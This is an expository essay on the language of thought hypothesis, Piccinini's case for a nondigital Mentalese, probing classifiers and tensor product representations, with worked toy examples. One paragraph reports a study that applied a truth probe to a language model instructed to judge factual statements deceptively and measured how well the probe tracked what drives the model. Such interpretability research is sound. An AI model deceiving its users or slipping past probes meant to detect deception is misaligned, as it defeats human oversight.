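# The Nondigital Language of Thought and the Reading of Structured Content from Neural Network Activations

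## The language of thought, digital codes and what a network's activations are

The language of thought hypothesis is the claim that at least some thinking uses mental representations built like sentences. If the hypothesis is right, a person who thinks that cats chase dogs is in a mental state with parts that stand for cats, for chasing and for dogs, and the meaning of the whole depends on what the parts mean and how they combine. Philosophers call such a system of representations Mentalese, or a language of thought (LOT), and they call its meaningful parts constituents. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, William of Ockham worked out the idea systematically around 1323. It fell out of discussion in the sixteenth century, and the philosopher Jerry Fodor revived it in 1975.

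Fodor was writing about human minds, but a related question now arises for artificial neural networks, which represent a sentence as long lists of numbers. Researchers can often recover facts about the sentence's structure from such a list, for example that its subject was "cats". Whether this means the network has a sentence-like code of its own depends on what such a code has to be. Fodor assumed that it would be digital, like a computer's code. In *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini (2025) argues that Fodor was wrong about brains and that a language of thought need not be digital.

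### Productivity and systematicity

Fodor and his allies argued for the hypothesis by pointing to abilities that thinkers have. One is productivity, the ability to form endless new thoughts. Someone who can think about John's daughter can also think about John's daughter's daughter, and so on until memory or lifespan runs out. A finite stock of mental words would explain this if the rules for combining them could be applied again to their own results. The weak point is the claim that the ability is unlimited. Nobody ever has more than finitely many thoughts, and Porot and Mandelbaum (2025), in *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, grant that there is no direct evidence for an unlimited ability.

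Thought is systematic, in that anyone who can think that cats chase dogs can also think that dogs chase cats. This is true even if no one can think infinitely many thoughts. Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn used it in 1988 to argue against neural networks as theories of the mind. If thinkers assemble thoughts from parts, then anyone who has the parts and rules for one thought has all they need to rearrange it. Neural networks don't guarantee this ability, because an engineer can wire one to represent both thoughts or to represent only "cats chase dogs".

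Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, illustrate the point with a language of only four sentences, aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A lookup table with four entries handles this language perfectly and is probably the most efficient way to do so. But if every speaker turned out to have exactly these four sentences, never just three of them, the table would not explain why, whereas an analysis into two names and a relation would. Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted an explanation of why minds are systematic, and they never denied that a network could behave systematically. Goodale and Mascarenhas apply this argument to a transformer network that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained on small invented languages in 2023 and presented as an answer to the challenge. The network performed poorly on rules only slightly outside its training data, but even perfect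 performance would not have explained why minds are systematic.

*Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) distinguishes behavioural systematicity, which is a pattern in a system's answers, from representational systematicity, which is structure in its internal code that would account for those answers. Evidence for the representational kind has to come from inside the system.

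The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa replied to Fodor that a compositional language of thought does not guarantee systematicity either, as *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports. If a rule allows "cats" to appear only as a subject, the thought that dogs chase cats becomes impossible, although every remaining thought still has parts. Goodale and Mascarenhas discuss a similar restriction and answer that it makes the system more complicated, so systematicity stays the default. That seems fair, but it leaves a weaker claim than Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted, which is that structure makes systematicity the natural outcome but does not guarantee it. The arguments so far also do not require digits. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, neither of them mentions computation.

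### Four versions of the hypothesis

Piccinini separates four claims that often share one name:

- Representational LOT: some cognitive states represent their targets in a language-like way. Ockham held this much.
- Computational LOT: Representational LOT is true, and the processing of these representations is computation of some kind.
- Classical LOT: Computational LOT is true, and both the representations and the computations are digital. This was Fodor's view.
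- Nonclassical LOT: Computational LOT is true, and both the representations and the computations are nondigital. Piccinini thinks that the evidence from neuroscience favours this version.

Piccinini defines a digit as a discrete state that belongs to one of finitely many types. The system must be able to tell the types apart reliably and string digits together in a clear order. Digits do not come in degrees. The typed letters of "cats" meet the definition because each belongs to one of twenty-six types, a smudged c is still a c, and the order of the four letters is clear. In a Classical language of thought, mental words would be digital in the same way, and mental operations would respond to their types and arrangement.

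A system can sort things into sharp categories without meeting this definition. People perceive abrupt boundaries in a physically smooth spectrum, and they walk, jog or run where a continuous range of gaits might have been possible. Piccinini points out that the neural states behind such categories are typically graded. For example, the activity of a population of neurons might cluster around one pattern for cats and another for dogs. These clusters are categories, but activity within the cat cluster still varies from one occasion to the next, later stages of processing may respond to that variation, and the patterns are not arranged in a string with a first and a last member. Piccinini holds that this kind of coding, which is categorical but not digital, is enough for Mentalese.

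Being digital is neither necessary nor sufficient for being language-like. A digital photograph consists of digits but is not language-like. Cursive handwriting is language, but Piccinini counts it as a nondigital medium, along with pictographs and logographs. In cursive, one letter runs into the next, and each letter's shape varies smoothly with the writer's hand.

The cursive example is open to dispute. A reader of cursive recovers letters from a finite alphabet in a definite order, so one could call the script a digital code written in an untidy medium. Piccinini could reply that the ink forms one continuous line and that separate letters appear only when someone transcribes it. The same dispute arises over neural networks, because a researcher who extracts labels from a network is also transcribing, and the labels will be discrete whether or not the activations are.

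In *The computational and the representational language of thought hypotheses*, David Chalmers defines Fodor's version by a different test: the smallest units with meaning, the mental words, must also be the smallest units on which the computation operates. Most neural networks fail this test because they spread the representation of a word over many units and compute with those units. Chalmers rejects Fodor's version but accepts structured representation, which he thinks large language models arguably have too. The two tests can give different results. An ordinary chip stores every number of a language model in bits, so the machine contains digits, but no bit is a mental word, and the model is therefore nonclassical by Chalmers's test. Piccinini also considers the model nonclassical, but because it encodes information as values along many continuous scales.

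Piccinini also sets a minimum for calling a system language-like. It must have constituents that function as subjects and predicates. These must combine into structures that function as atomic sentences, such as "cats chase dogs". Those structures must then combine into ones that function as complex sentences, such as "cats chase dogs and dogs bark". Words like "all" and "some" are a refinement beyond this minimum.

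This is a stricter standard than some defenders of the hypothesis set. Porot and Mandelbaum list six typical properties of a language of thought, which they and Jake Quilty-Dunn had proposed in 2023: discrete constituents, roles that are independent of what fills them, predicates that apply to arguments, logical operators, transitions between thoughts that depend on the thoughts' form, and abstract content. Piccinini replies that even all six together, as their proponents describe them, are not enough for a language. For instance, people can track an object while its properties change, which means they attach properties to objects, but a mind could do that without sentences. By the same standard, a researcher who recovers "cats" and "subject" from a network has found a candidate constituent, but still has to show that it combines with a predicate and that whole sentences combine in turn.

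### Activation vectors and probes

A neural network computes in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights that training has set, and passes on a new list. An activation vector is the list that the network holds at one layer and one position while it processes an input. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, text enters as a row of words or word pieces, and every position has its own vector at every layer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of networks, give the rule by which the vector changes from layer to layer. In simplified notation it is

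h(new) = h(old) + a + m

where h(old) is the vector from the previous layer, a is what the attention component brings in from the various positions in the text, and m is the output of a component that works on each position separately. Each layer adds to a running total, so the contribution of an early layer can persist to the end.

A network's activations don't look like a sentence. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) print a syntax tree next to a vector for the same sentence, which begins 0.15164, 0.30177, −0.016763. No part of the vector is recognisably the subject. A single number usually doesn't stand for one thing either, because, as Barez and colleagues explain, a single unit often responds strongly to several unrelated concepts. McCoy and colleagues argue that the vector still contains the sentence's structure as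 tensor products, which multiply a vector for each word by a vector for its role.

The usual instrument for finding such content is a probe, a small model that predicts some property of the input from the network's activation vectors. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, called the basic idea simple, and a toy case is enough to show it. Suppose that a network's activation vectors have only three numbers: h1, h2 and h3. A researcher runs the network on many sentences, records the vector for each, and labels it with the sentence's subject. The network itself stays as it is. A training program then adjusts the probe's weights until the probe gives the right label for as many of the recorded vectors as possible. Let the result be

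score = 2 × h1 − h2 − 0.5

with the label "subject: cats" for any score above zero and "subject: dogs" for the rest.

| Sentence | Activation vector | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| cats chase dogs | (0.9, 0.2, −0.4) | 1.1 | subject: cats |
| dogs chase cats | (0.1, 0.8, −0.3) | −1.1 | subject: dogs |
| cats chase birds (not in the training set) | (0.7, 0.4, 0.6) | 0.5 | subject: cats |

The probe turns graded numbers into one of two labels, so scores of 1.1 and 0.5 get the same label. It would also give one of its two labels to "it rained". Its two-label output is therefore not evidence that the network's own code is digital or has a place for subjects.

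Accuracy on new sentences is better evidence, but it is evidence only that the information is present. In the toy case, the probe does not use the third number. Suppose the network's next layer depends only on that number. Changing the first number for "cats chase dogs" from 0.9 to 0.1 then lowers the probe's score to −0.5 and flips its label to "subject: dogs", but does not change the network's behavior. Barez and colleagues accordingly accept probes as evidence that activations encode a property, but not that the network uses it. They add that a probe's failure does not prove that the property is absent. *What do your logits know?* (2026) notes that a model's internal vectors are rich and redundant compared with its output, which is a reason to expect them to contain unused information.

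Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured the gap in a real network. They applied an existing probe for truth to Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a language model instructed to judge factual statements deceptively. They broke the model's activations into 16,384 simpler components and ranked these twice, once by alignment with the probe's weights and once by how sensitive the model's true-or-false answer was to them. Twelve components appeared in the top hundred of both rankings, compared with fewer than one expected by chance. Removing components that ranked high on both lists flipped between 13 and 27 per cent of the answers. Removing those that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6 per cent, and removing random ones flipped 1 per cent. The probe's weights were thus a poor guide to what drives the model, but far from useless. The experiment covers one model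 and one probe, and it concerns truth, which may not behave like grammatical roles.

Philosophers also disagree about what a constituent is. In 1990, Fodor and Brian McLaughlin argued that a constituent must be present whenever the whole is, as the word "cats" is present on any page that bears the sentence "cats chase dogs". A vector of blended numbers does not obviously meet that requirement. Their opponents, including Chalmers and Paul Smolensky, allowed constituents that are not literal parts, provided that some computation can extract them from the whole. A probe is such a computation, but the researcher supplies it, and the network may not perform anything like it. If a probe recovers "subject: cats" from an activation vector, the researcher may have found a constituent that the network uses, or may have imposed a description on a pattern that has no such part.

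## Evidence from hardware: brains, and whether the argument carries over to artificial networks

Probing alone cannot show whether a system uses the constituents that a probe recovers. Piccinini instead asks which representations a system's physical machinery could process, and he uses the answer to rule out Classical LOT as a theory of brains. His argument is about neurons, so how far it applies to artificial networks depends on how much of it relies on facts specific to neurons.

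### The eliminative argument

Piccinini starts from the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between the function a system computes, the algorithm and representations it uses to compute that function, and the physical implementation. Piccinini adds another level, the architecture, between the algorithm and the hardware. The architecture consists of the processors, memory and other working parts, and the way they are organised. In an ordinary computer, the function might be multiplication, the algorithm might add up partial products, the architecture is a processor with a memory, and the hardware is a microchip. Engineers once built the same architecture out of vacuum tubes and relays, but not every material would have worked, because a digital algorithm cannot run on a device that has no parts that work as logic gates.

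The argument then goes like this:

1. Language-like representations can play a part in thinking only if some architecture processes them.
2. Classical LOT needs an architecture that stores and processes digits.
3. Brains have no such architecture, so Classical LOT is false of brains.
4. Human brains nevertheless process some language-like representations, and they do so by computation.
5. That computation must be nondigital, as Nonclassical LOT holds.

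Fodor and Pylyshyn denied that neuroscience could matter in this way. Goodale and Mascarenhas recount that Fodor and Pylyshyn advised researchers who model the mind with neural networks to stop trying to explain cognition and to explain instead how networks implement a symbolic system. On that view, neuroscientists can only find out what the representations discovered by psychologists are made of. Piccinini answers that evidence about neurons is also evidence about architecture, and that the architecture limits which representations are possible.

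Piccinini also rejects arguments for Classical LOT that don't look at brains. In these arguments, Classical LOT is probably true because it can explain some ability that a rival architecture cannot. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, for example, proved in 1969 that simple two-layer networks cannot compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The proof rules out those networks but no other nonclassical design. Some defenders of Classical LOT reply that human competence, memory limits aside, matches that of a universal computer. Piccinini grants that people can follow any instructions they can memorise, but he sees no reason why they must store the instructions in digits. Many different inner structures can produce the same behaviour, which also limits what he can say about language models.

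### What brains lack

Classical LOT has three versions. The Weak version requires only that digital systems of some kind carry out cognition. The Moderate version adds digital processors with a separate digital memory, and the Strong version adds programs stored in that memory. Evidence about the brain's code counts against all three, but evidence about memory, modules and learning does not affect the Weak version.

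Neurons communicate mainly by spikes, brief electrical pulses that either happen or don't. This led Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts to model the brain as a digital circuit in 1943. But reading pulses as a string of digits also requires dividing time into intervals. A computer's clock does this, so a wire that is on, off, on and on over four ticks carries the string 1011. Spikes do not fall into well-defined intervals, so there is no fact about whether a silent stretch contains one zero or five. Spikes from different neurons are also only roughly synchronous. Their rate and timing are what matter, and these vary by degrees. In the 1990s, some neuroscientists searched for repeating groups of three or four spikes, which could have served as a digital code, but the patterns turned out to be statistical artefacts.

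A digital code also needs positions. In the numeral 407, the 4 stands for hundreds because it is third from the right. Brains use position too. In the primary visual cortex, neighbouring columns of cells respond to neighbouring parts of the visual field, but the activity in each column is graded, and the columns blend into one another instead of forming separate slots. Piccinini makes the same point about the information that brains encode in the strengths of connections and in patterns across whole populations.

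The Moderate and Strong versions need processors that are separate from memory and receive inputs of a definite size. In brains, one structure often takes part in many functions, several structures can perform the same function, and what a structure does changes gradually with the task. Piccinini acknowledges that researchers dispute how far the brain departs from strict modularity. He is more confident about memory. A digital processor can fetch any stored item from an array of addressed memory cells, and he knows of no neural memory that works this way. The neurons that store information also process it and change their connections as they do so, whereas in a digital computer learning and computing happen at different times.

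The best candidate for a digital store in the brain is RNA, a chain molecule built from a few types of unit. Experimenters have passed a simple form of learning from one sea slug to another by transferring RNA, and Hessameddin Akhlaghpour showed in 2022 that operations similar to those in cells would be enough for universal digital computation. Piccinini objects that nobody has found cells that use RNA this way. He adds that the results of RNA computation would have to become spike trains, which are not digital, before they could drive thought or behaviour. The lack of evidence is the stronger objection. The second is weak because a computer's output also has to become light or sound before anyone can use it, and the computer is still digital.

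### Could nondigital neurons run a digital machine?

Two anonymous readers of Piccinini's paper pointed out that even if all of this is right about neurons, large populations of them might together have higher-level states that behave like discrete symbols and follow rules. Similarly, one computer can run a program that imitates another, called a virtual machine, and software written for the imitated computer works as usual. A defender of Classical LOT could therefore accept every finding about spikes and still hold that the brain runs a digital virtual machine.

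Piccinini replies that a virtual machine, in this sense, consists of data and instructions in the memory of a digital computer. Running one requires digital storage, addresses and a control system that fetches the right item at the right moment. He argues that the objection begs the question, because the dispute is about whether the brain has these parts.

The charge works only against the term "virtual machine". The objection requires nondigital parts whose organised activity is digital at a higher level, not a stored program, and every computer has such parts. The voltage in a transistor varies continuously, but designers arrange circuits so that all voltages within one range have the same effect and all voltages within another range have a different effect. The two ranges then serve as 0 and 1. No digital memory beneath the transistors maintains this arrangement. If every digital layer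 needed another digital layer below it, there could be no computers. Piccinini's own reply begs the question, because treating virtual machines as something that only digital computers can run assumes much of what he set out to show.

Piccinini has a better answer elsewhere in the paper. Making continuous matter behave digitally takes precise placement of the parts, clocks to synchronise them and controls that let only selected states count at selected times. Neuroscientists have found no sign of this in brains. Neurons connect to each other in a mixture of order and randomness, and the activity of large populations seems to be as graded as the spikes that make it up. An anonymous reader doubted that neuroscience's methods could detect a digital architecture, since they had failed on a simple microprocessor. Piccinini replies that finer-grained methods had succeeded on the same chip.

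This empirical argument makes a digital layer in the brain unlikely but does not rule it out. In 2020, Christos Papadimitriou and colleagues described an idealised model in which groups of spiking neurons can carry out any digital computation. Piccinini allows that some neural systems may be roughly digital at a coarse level when people follow memorised instructions step by step. He concludes that the evidence has "ruled out" Classical LOT, but it would be fairer to call the theory unsupported.

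### Piccinini's evidence for language-like representations

Ruling out Classical LOT does not establish the nonclassical version, because brains might have no language of thought at all. Piccinini therefore needs evidence that some neural representations are language-like, which he finds in outer speech, inner speech and grammar.

The sound of a sentence leaves out much of its structure. "The dog chased the man with the stick" sounds the same whether the dog or the man had the stick, so a listener who decides between the two readings must represent structure that isn't in the sound. When people speak and listen, recordings also show neural activity that mirrors some of the structure of the utterances. Many people report an inner monologue, and inner speech has its own neural signatures. Wolfram Hinzen and colleagues argue from grammar that thoughts that include grammatical person (the difference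 between "I" and "you") and tense must have language-like representations, because these features have no known counterparts outside language.

The conclusion is much narrower than Fodor's. It covers the representations people use when they speak, understand speech, talk to themselves or think thoughts they could put into words. It does not require a Mentalese separate from natural language.

Piccinini thinks evidence for anything more is hard to find. Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues have argued that humans have several inner languages resembling computer languages. They found that people remember regular sequences, such as AABBAABB or the corners of a square, better than irregular ones, and brain recordings suggest that people store the regular sequences in a compressed form that reflects repetition and nesting. Piccinini accepts that the sequences are compressed, but a nondigital code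 without words or sentences could be compressed too.

### Reasoning without the language network

If people reason in something like natural language, logical tasks should engage the brain areas that process sentences. Kean, Fung and colleagues tested this in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning* (2026) by scanning 29 adults with functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks changes in blood oxygen that accompany neural activity. They first located each person's language network by comparing its responses to sentences and to lists of nonwords. At least 17 people then did each reasoning task.

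In the inductive task, participants worked out a rule, such as one that turns the list [5, 7] into [7, 5, 7]. In the comparison condition, they applied a rule that the experimenters had revealed. In the deductive task, they judged arguments of the form "if A then B; not B; so not A", which people find harder than "if A then B; A; so B". In the pattern task, they looked for the odd one out among four geometric images.

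| Comparison | Extra response in the language network (% signal change) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences over nonwords | 1.55 | below 0.0001 |
| Working out a rule over applying it | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| Harder over easier deductions | −0.04 | 0.71 |
| Harder over easier patterns | 0.15 | 0.12 |

Of the reasoning tasks, only rule induction produced a reliable extra response in the language network, and it was about a sixth as large as the extra response to sentences. The deduction problems activated the network about as much as ordinary sentences did, as expected for anything people have to read, but harder deductions did not increase the response.

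Kean and colleagues also tested two men, S.A. and G.S., with severe aphasia, a loss of language through brain damage. Both performed at or near chance on several grammar tests and had great difficulty telling who did what to whom in sentences like "The diver splashed the dolphin". Yet S.A. worked out 19 of 25 rules and G.S. 39 of 40, results comparable to those of healthy people their age. On a test of geometric patterns, they scored 2.3 and 1.8 standard deviations above the average for their age.

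Neither patient did a purely deductive task, because the deduction problems were verbal. The study also tested only adults, so it doesn't rule out that children need language to learn to reason. But two patients are enough to show that a person can work out rules and patterns without intact grammar.

This limits how much of thinking Piccinini's evidence covers, though it doesn't contradict his view of speech. For example, he cites studies in which inner speech improves some kinds of thinking, but Kean and colleagues answer that people may use words to record intermediate results, much as they use diagrams, without thinking in words. If logical reasoning uses a language of thought, that language seems to be outside the language network.

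Kean and colleagues consider a probabilistic language of thought perhaps the most promising of the theories on which people reason by applying rules to abstract symbols. It holds that the mind runs symbolic programs over concepts that carry probabilities. Their brain scans do not provide evidence for it over the alternatives they list, such as reasoning with spatial mental models or stored templates. Rule induction and the pattern task engaged the multiple demand network, a set of areas that respond to many kinds of demanding task, while deduction engaged other frontal and parietal areas. These results show where the brain does each task, but not the format it uses. Piccinini notes that the exact probabilistic inference in such theories would exceed any brain's resources, so a brain could only approximate it, which it could do without digits.

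Creatures without language could also provide evidence of a language of thought outside language. Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2023), in *The best game in town*, conjecture that all six of their marks of a language of thought occur together in nonlinguistic thought. Carey (2023), in *Do nonlinguistic creatures deploy mental symbols for logical connectives in reasoning?*, accepts that some of the marks occur there but disputes the evidence that all six do. This evidence is hard to interpret, as an experiment that Piccinini discusses shows. An animal sees someone hide food in one of two cups, sees that one cup is empty, and chooses the other. The animal behaves as if it had reasoned "A or B; not A; so B", but fairly simple networks that contain no sentences can perform the same logical operations.

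### Spatial cells as mental words

Finding neurons that work like words would make the case for a language of thought more direct. Kazanina and Poeppel, in *The neural ingredients for a language of thought are available* (2023), propose that the rodent navigation system contains such neurons. Border cells fire when the animal is next to a boundary, whether it is a wall of any of several colours and textures or a sheer drop, so they respond to a fairly abstract feature. Kazanina and Poeppel treat such a cell as the predicate BOUNDARY(X), which is true if place X contains a boundary and false otherwise. Object cells fire near any object, including unfamiliar ones, even in the dark. Kazanina and Poeppel therefore argue that the role is independent of its filler, the particular object that occupies it.

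Other cells combine two predicates. One type fires only when the animal is in a certain place and faces a certain direction. When the animal moves to a new environment, the cell's preferred direction stays the same, but its preferred place changes. Kazanina and Poeppel infer that the brain computes the combination afresh in each setting, as it would need to in order to form new thoughts from old concepts.

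In 2024, van Bree objected in *Why the neural ingredients for a language of thought are not like spatial cells* that some spatial cells no longer fire for any location when the environment changes. A mental word has to be reusable, and a cell is not reusable if it stands for a boundary in one room and for nothing in the next. The same problem arises if the word is a whole population of cells, because the membership of the population also changes. Van Bree concludes that some unknown mechanism assigns roles to cells, and that this mechanism, if anything, is the ingredient to look for. He adds that Kazanina and Poeppel do not explain how the brain represents the fillers, here particular locations, or how it inserts them into the predicates.

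He also objects that spatial combinations have no order. "John loves Mary" differs from "Mary loves John", whereas a boundary to the west and an object to the south make the same scene in whichever order we list them. This proves less than he intends. "Cats chase dogs and birds sing" also keeps its meaning when its two halves trade places. And the scene does change if the fillers trade places, so that the boundary is to the south and the object to the west. The cells lack a predicate like "chase", whose two places have different roles. Kazanina and Poeppel list multiplace predicates among their open questions, along with negation, quantifiers and variables. By Piccinini's minimum standard, they have candidates for predicates and for a simple kind of conjunction, but not yet a language.

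The labels given to cells can also be too narrow. Dong (2024), in *Between Fodor and Sellars*, cites research in which place cells respond to odours, sounds, timing and rewards as well as to location. An experimenter who varies only location will miss these other responses and may conclude that the cell represents location alone. Researchers who label the units of an artificial network run the same risk.

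### What carries over to language models

Most of Piccinini's evidence about brains does not apply to language models. Standard language models have no spikes. They keep their weights in addressable memory, and the weights normally stay fixed while the model answers, so learning and processing happen at different times. A language model's memory and learning are therefore more like a digital computer's than a brain's. The general premise that representations need an architecture that can process them still applies. Researchers on artificial networks are better placed to apply it than neuroscientists, because people designed the architecture and know every operation in it.

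The premise that the system computes is also safer for artificial networks than for brains. *Author's Reply to Corey Maley*, a defence of the 2025 book *The Idealized Mind*, accepts computational models of the brain as legitimate science but treats the further step of showing that neural systems literally compute as problematic. Piccinini needs that step for brains, but nobody disputes that software on a chip computes.

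Piccinini gives four ways in which large language models are nonclassical:

- They encode information as values along many continuous scales.
- They do not encode syntactic structure explicitly. They compress statistical patterns at several levels, from parts of words to the topic of a whole discourse.
- They process information with nondigital operations, such as matrix multiplication and the weighting of different positions by attention.
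- They learn by association and do not explicitly test hypotheses.

The point about operations adds little to the point about encoding, since Piccinini infers the first from the second. The point about learning does not establish the format of what a network has learned, because gradual adjustment of the weights could in principle produce discrete states. The claim that models do not encode syntax explicitly concerns what training produces, which nobody can establish from the architecture alone. That claim is at least partly wrong if McCoy and colleagues are right that activation vectors contain a sentence's structure as tensor products.

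The text that a language model takes in and puts out is also digital. It consists of tokens, which are words or word pieces from a finite vocabulary in a definite order, and these meet Piccinini's definition of digits. He puts networks with digital inputs and outputs but nondigital operations in a grey area between Classical and Nonclassical, and says their classification hardly matters for his argument about brains. It matters more for language models, because a model working through a problem in writing takes its own earlier tokens back in as input. Part of its memory for the problem is therefore a string of digits, and the nondigital part has to be the activations between input and output.

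But digital chips store the activations. A common format gives each number 16 bits, which allows at most 65,536 values. An activation vector is therefore literally a string of digits, since its states belong to finitely many types, the machine can reliably tell them apart, and they have a definite order. If "nondigital" described the machine, it would be false of language models.

The argument has to describe the code at the level of activation vectors, where differences of degree matter. The toy probe from the previous section computed 2 × h1 − h2 − 0.5. Raising h1 from 0.90 to 0.91 raises the score by 0.02, and raising it twice as far raises the score by 0.04. The score depends on the size of the number, not on the pattern of bits that stores it. Engineers can often store a model's numbers in a coarser 8-bit format, which allows only 256 values, with little change in the model's behaviour.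 Spelling can't be rounded this way, because replacing each letter of "cats" with the nearest letter in a ten-letter alphabet would destroy the word.

So a nondigital architecture can run on a digital one. A language model is close to a virtual machine in Piccinini's strict sense, with a program and data in digital memory. This weakens his position on brains. If he can classify a language model by its activation vectors and ignore the chip, a defender of Classical LOT can classify a brain by the activity of its neural populations and ignore the spikes. Piccinini can still ask for evidence of a digital level in the brain, but he cannot rule one out in principle.

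The same possibility arises inside the network. Training might sort activation vectors into clusters and produce later layers that ignore all variation within a cluster. The vectors would then carry a digital code, even though every operation on them was continuous. The architecture alone does not rule this out.

### The risk of circularity

Piccinini also cites language models as evidence for a language of thought. He writes that they provide "direct confirmation" of Representational and Computational LOT to the extent that they process language by having states that mirror linguistic structure. The confirmation therefore depends on whether a network's states mirror linguistic structure, which is what researchers who use probes are trying to find out.

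Suppose the researcher appeals to Nonclassical LOT to justify treating a pattern in a network's activations as the subject of a sentence, and that Nonclassical LOT rests partly on the claim that networks have subjects and predicates in their activations. Then the probe's result supports Nonclassical LOT only if one already uses Nonclassical LOT to interpret the result.

Even flawless English would not show that a model has constituents for a probe to find, because many inner structures can produce the same behaviour. Piccinini argued this against the classicists, and it is as true of networks as of brains. For example, the lookup table that Goodale and Mascarenhas describe handles its four-sentence language perfectly without analysing any sentence into parts.

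Piccinini uses language models in one way that avoids the circle. Classicists have claimed that only a Classical architecture could acquire and process language. Language models are a counterexample if they process language well and their architecture is nonclassical, and we can establish both without a probe. A classicist could answer that training has produced a Classical system inside the network, but would then need evidence from inside the network. Even if the counterexample holds, it does not show that the network has a nondigital Mentalese, because the network may have no Mentalese at all.

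Alternatively, the hypothesis can rest on human speech, inner speech and grammar, without evidence from language models. It then has independent support, but only for brains, and extending it to artificial networks requires an argument by analogy. Humans process language with graded codes and have language-like representations. Language models also process language with graded codes, so perhaps they have such representations too. The analogy is suggestive, but Piccinini's own theory weakens it. He holds that neural representations get their content partly from continuous feedback from the body and the environment, and that his Nonclassical LOT requires cognition to be situated in this way. A model trained only on text has neither a body nor such feedback. Its activations could still have the structure of sentences, but his reasons for thinking that human representations have content would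 not apply to them.

The most promising solution is to test the condition itself, by changing a network's activations and checking whether its behaviour changes as it should if the supposed structure is there. Researchers can draw predictions from nonclassical LOT without assuming that it is true. Its contribution is to remove the objection that a network without digits in its activations should not be expected to have constituents there. Before anyone can test for constituents, however, there has to be some way for a list of continuous numbers to represent "cats chase dogs" differently from "dogs chase cats".

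## How a vector of continuous numbers can hold a sentence

The simplest way to turn a sentence into a vector is to give every word a vector and add them. Let cats be (1, 0), dogs be (0, 1) and chase be (0.5, 0.5). "Cats chase dogs" becomes (1.5, 1.5), and so does "dogs chase cats", because a sum is the same in any order. The vector shows which words are in the sentence but not who is chasing whom.

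Many methods for interpreting networks assume sums of this kind. McCoy and colleagues trace these methods to the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that each concept has its own vector and that an activation vector is the sum of the vectors for the concepts present. The hypothesis has worked well for finding single concepts, but a plain sum doesn't record how they are arranged. It can't distinguish 4 − 7 from 7 − 4, or "if P, then Q" from "if Q, then P". Cognitive scientists call the need to bind each element to its position the binding problem.

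One solution is to keep adding vectors but give each word a separate vector for each position, so that cats-as-subject and cats-as-object are two unrelated items. With 10,000 nouns and two positions, the network has to learn 20,000 vectors, and a third position adds another 10,000. McCoy and colleagues think language models are unlikely to work this way. Such a code would also give no reason to expect systematicity, because a network could have a vector for cats-as-subject but lack one for cats-as-object.

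Another way is to set aside separate units for each position. *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (Smolensky, 1990) gives the example of NETtalk, an early network that learned to pronounce written English. It took in seven letters at a time and had a separate group of input units for each position. This works, but a network with seven groups can hold at most seven letters. Smolensky wanted a code in which positions, like words, could be patterns spread over many shared units, so he proposed the tensor product representation (TPR).

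### A tensor product by hand

A TPR treats a sentence as a set of fillers (here, words), each bound to a role (here, a grammatical position). Each filler and each role has a vector. Binding a filler to a role means multiplying every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector and writing the products in a grid, with one row for each filler number and one column for each role number. This grid is the tensor product of the two vectors, written f ⊗ r.

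Keep cats = (1, 0) and dogs = (0, 1), and let subject = (1, 0) and object = (0.6, 0.8). Leaving out the verb keeps the grids small:

- cats ⊗ subject has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 0).
- dogs ⊗ object has the rows (0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8).
- Their sum, which stands for "cats chase dogs", has the rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8).

For "dogs chase cats", the same procedure gives the rows (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0). The two sentences now have different codes.

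Each sentence needs a different code, and it must be possible to get the words back out of that code, which Smolensky calls unbinding. Arbitrary serial numbers would meet only the first requirement. Multiplying the grid by the subject vector does not recover the subject exactly. The first row gives 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1, and the second gives 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6. The result, (1, 0.6), mixes the vector for cats with some of the vector for dogs.

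Smolensky works out how bad the contamination is. When role i's own vector serves as the reader, the filler of another role j intrudes with the relative weight

(r_j · r_i) / (r_i · r_i)

where the dot means multiplying two vectors number by number and adding up the products. In the example this is 0.6 / 1. For role vectors of equal length, the weight is the cosine of the angle between them, here about 53 degrees. Perpendicular role vectors have no contamination at all.

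A better reader removes the contamination even though the roles overlap. The reader for the subject must give 1 when multiplied by the subject vector and 0 when multiplied by the object vector, and (1, −0.75) does both. For the grid for "cats chase dogs", it gives 1 from the first row and 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 from the second, so it returns (1, 0), the vector for cats. The reader for the object is (0, 1.25). Fernandez, Çelikyılmaz and colleagues (2018) give the general method in *Learning and Analyzing Vector Encoding of Symbolic Representations*. If the role vectors are the columns of a matrix, the readers are the rows of its inverse.

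| Sentence | Rows of the grid | Subject, read with (1, −0.75) | Object, read with (0, 1.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| cats chase dogs | (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) | (1, 0): cats | (0, 1): dogs |
| dogs chase cats | (0.6, 0.8), (1, 0) | (0, 1): dogs | (1, 0): cats |
| cats chase cats | (1.6, 0.8), (0, 0) | (1, 0): cats | (1, 0): cats |

The same two readers work for any fillers, including pairs that have never occurred together and fillers that aren't words. If the subject is a blend of 0.7 cats and 0.3 dogs, the subject reader returns (0.7, 0.3). This constituent has a definite grammatical role, but its content varies by degrees, so a code can have sentence-like structure without having digits. Piccinini's Nonclassical LOT requires such a code to be possible, but the example doesn't show that any brain or network uses one.

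### When the words can't be recovered

Smolensky proved that unbinding is exact if each role has only one filler and the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others.

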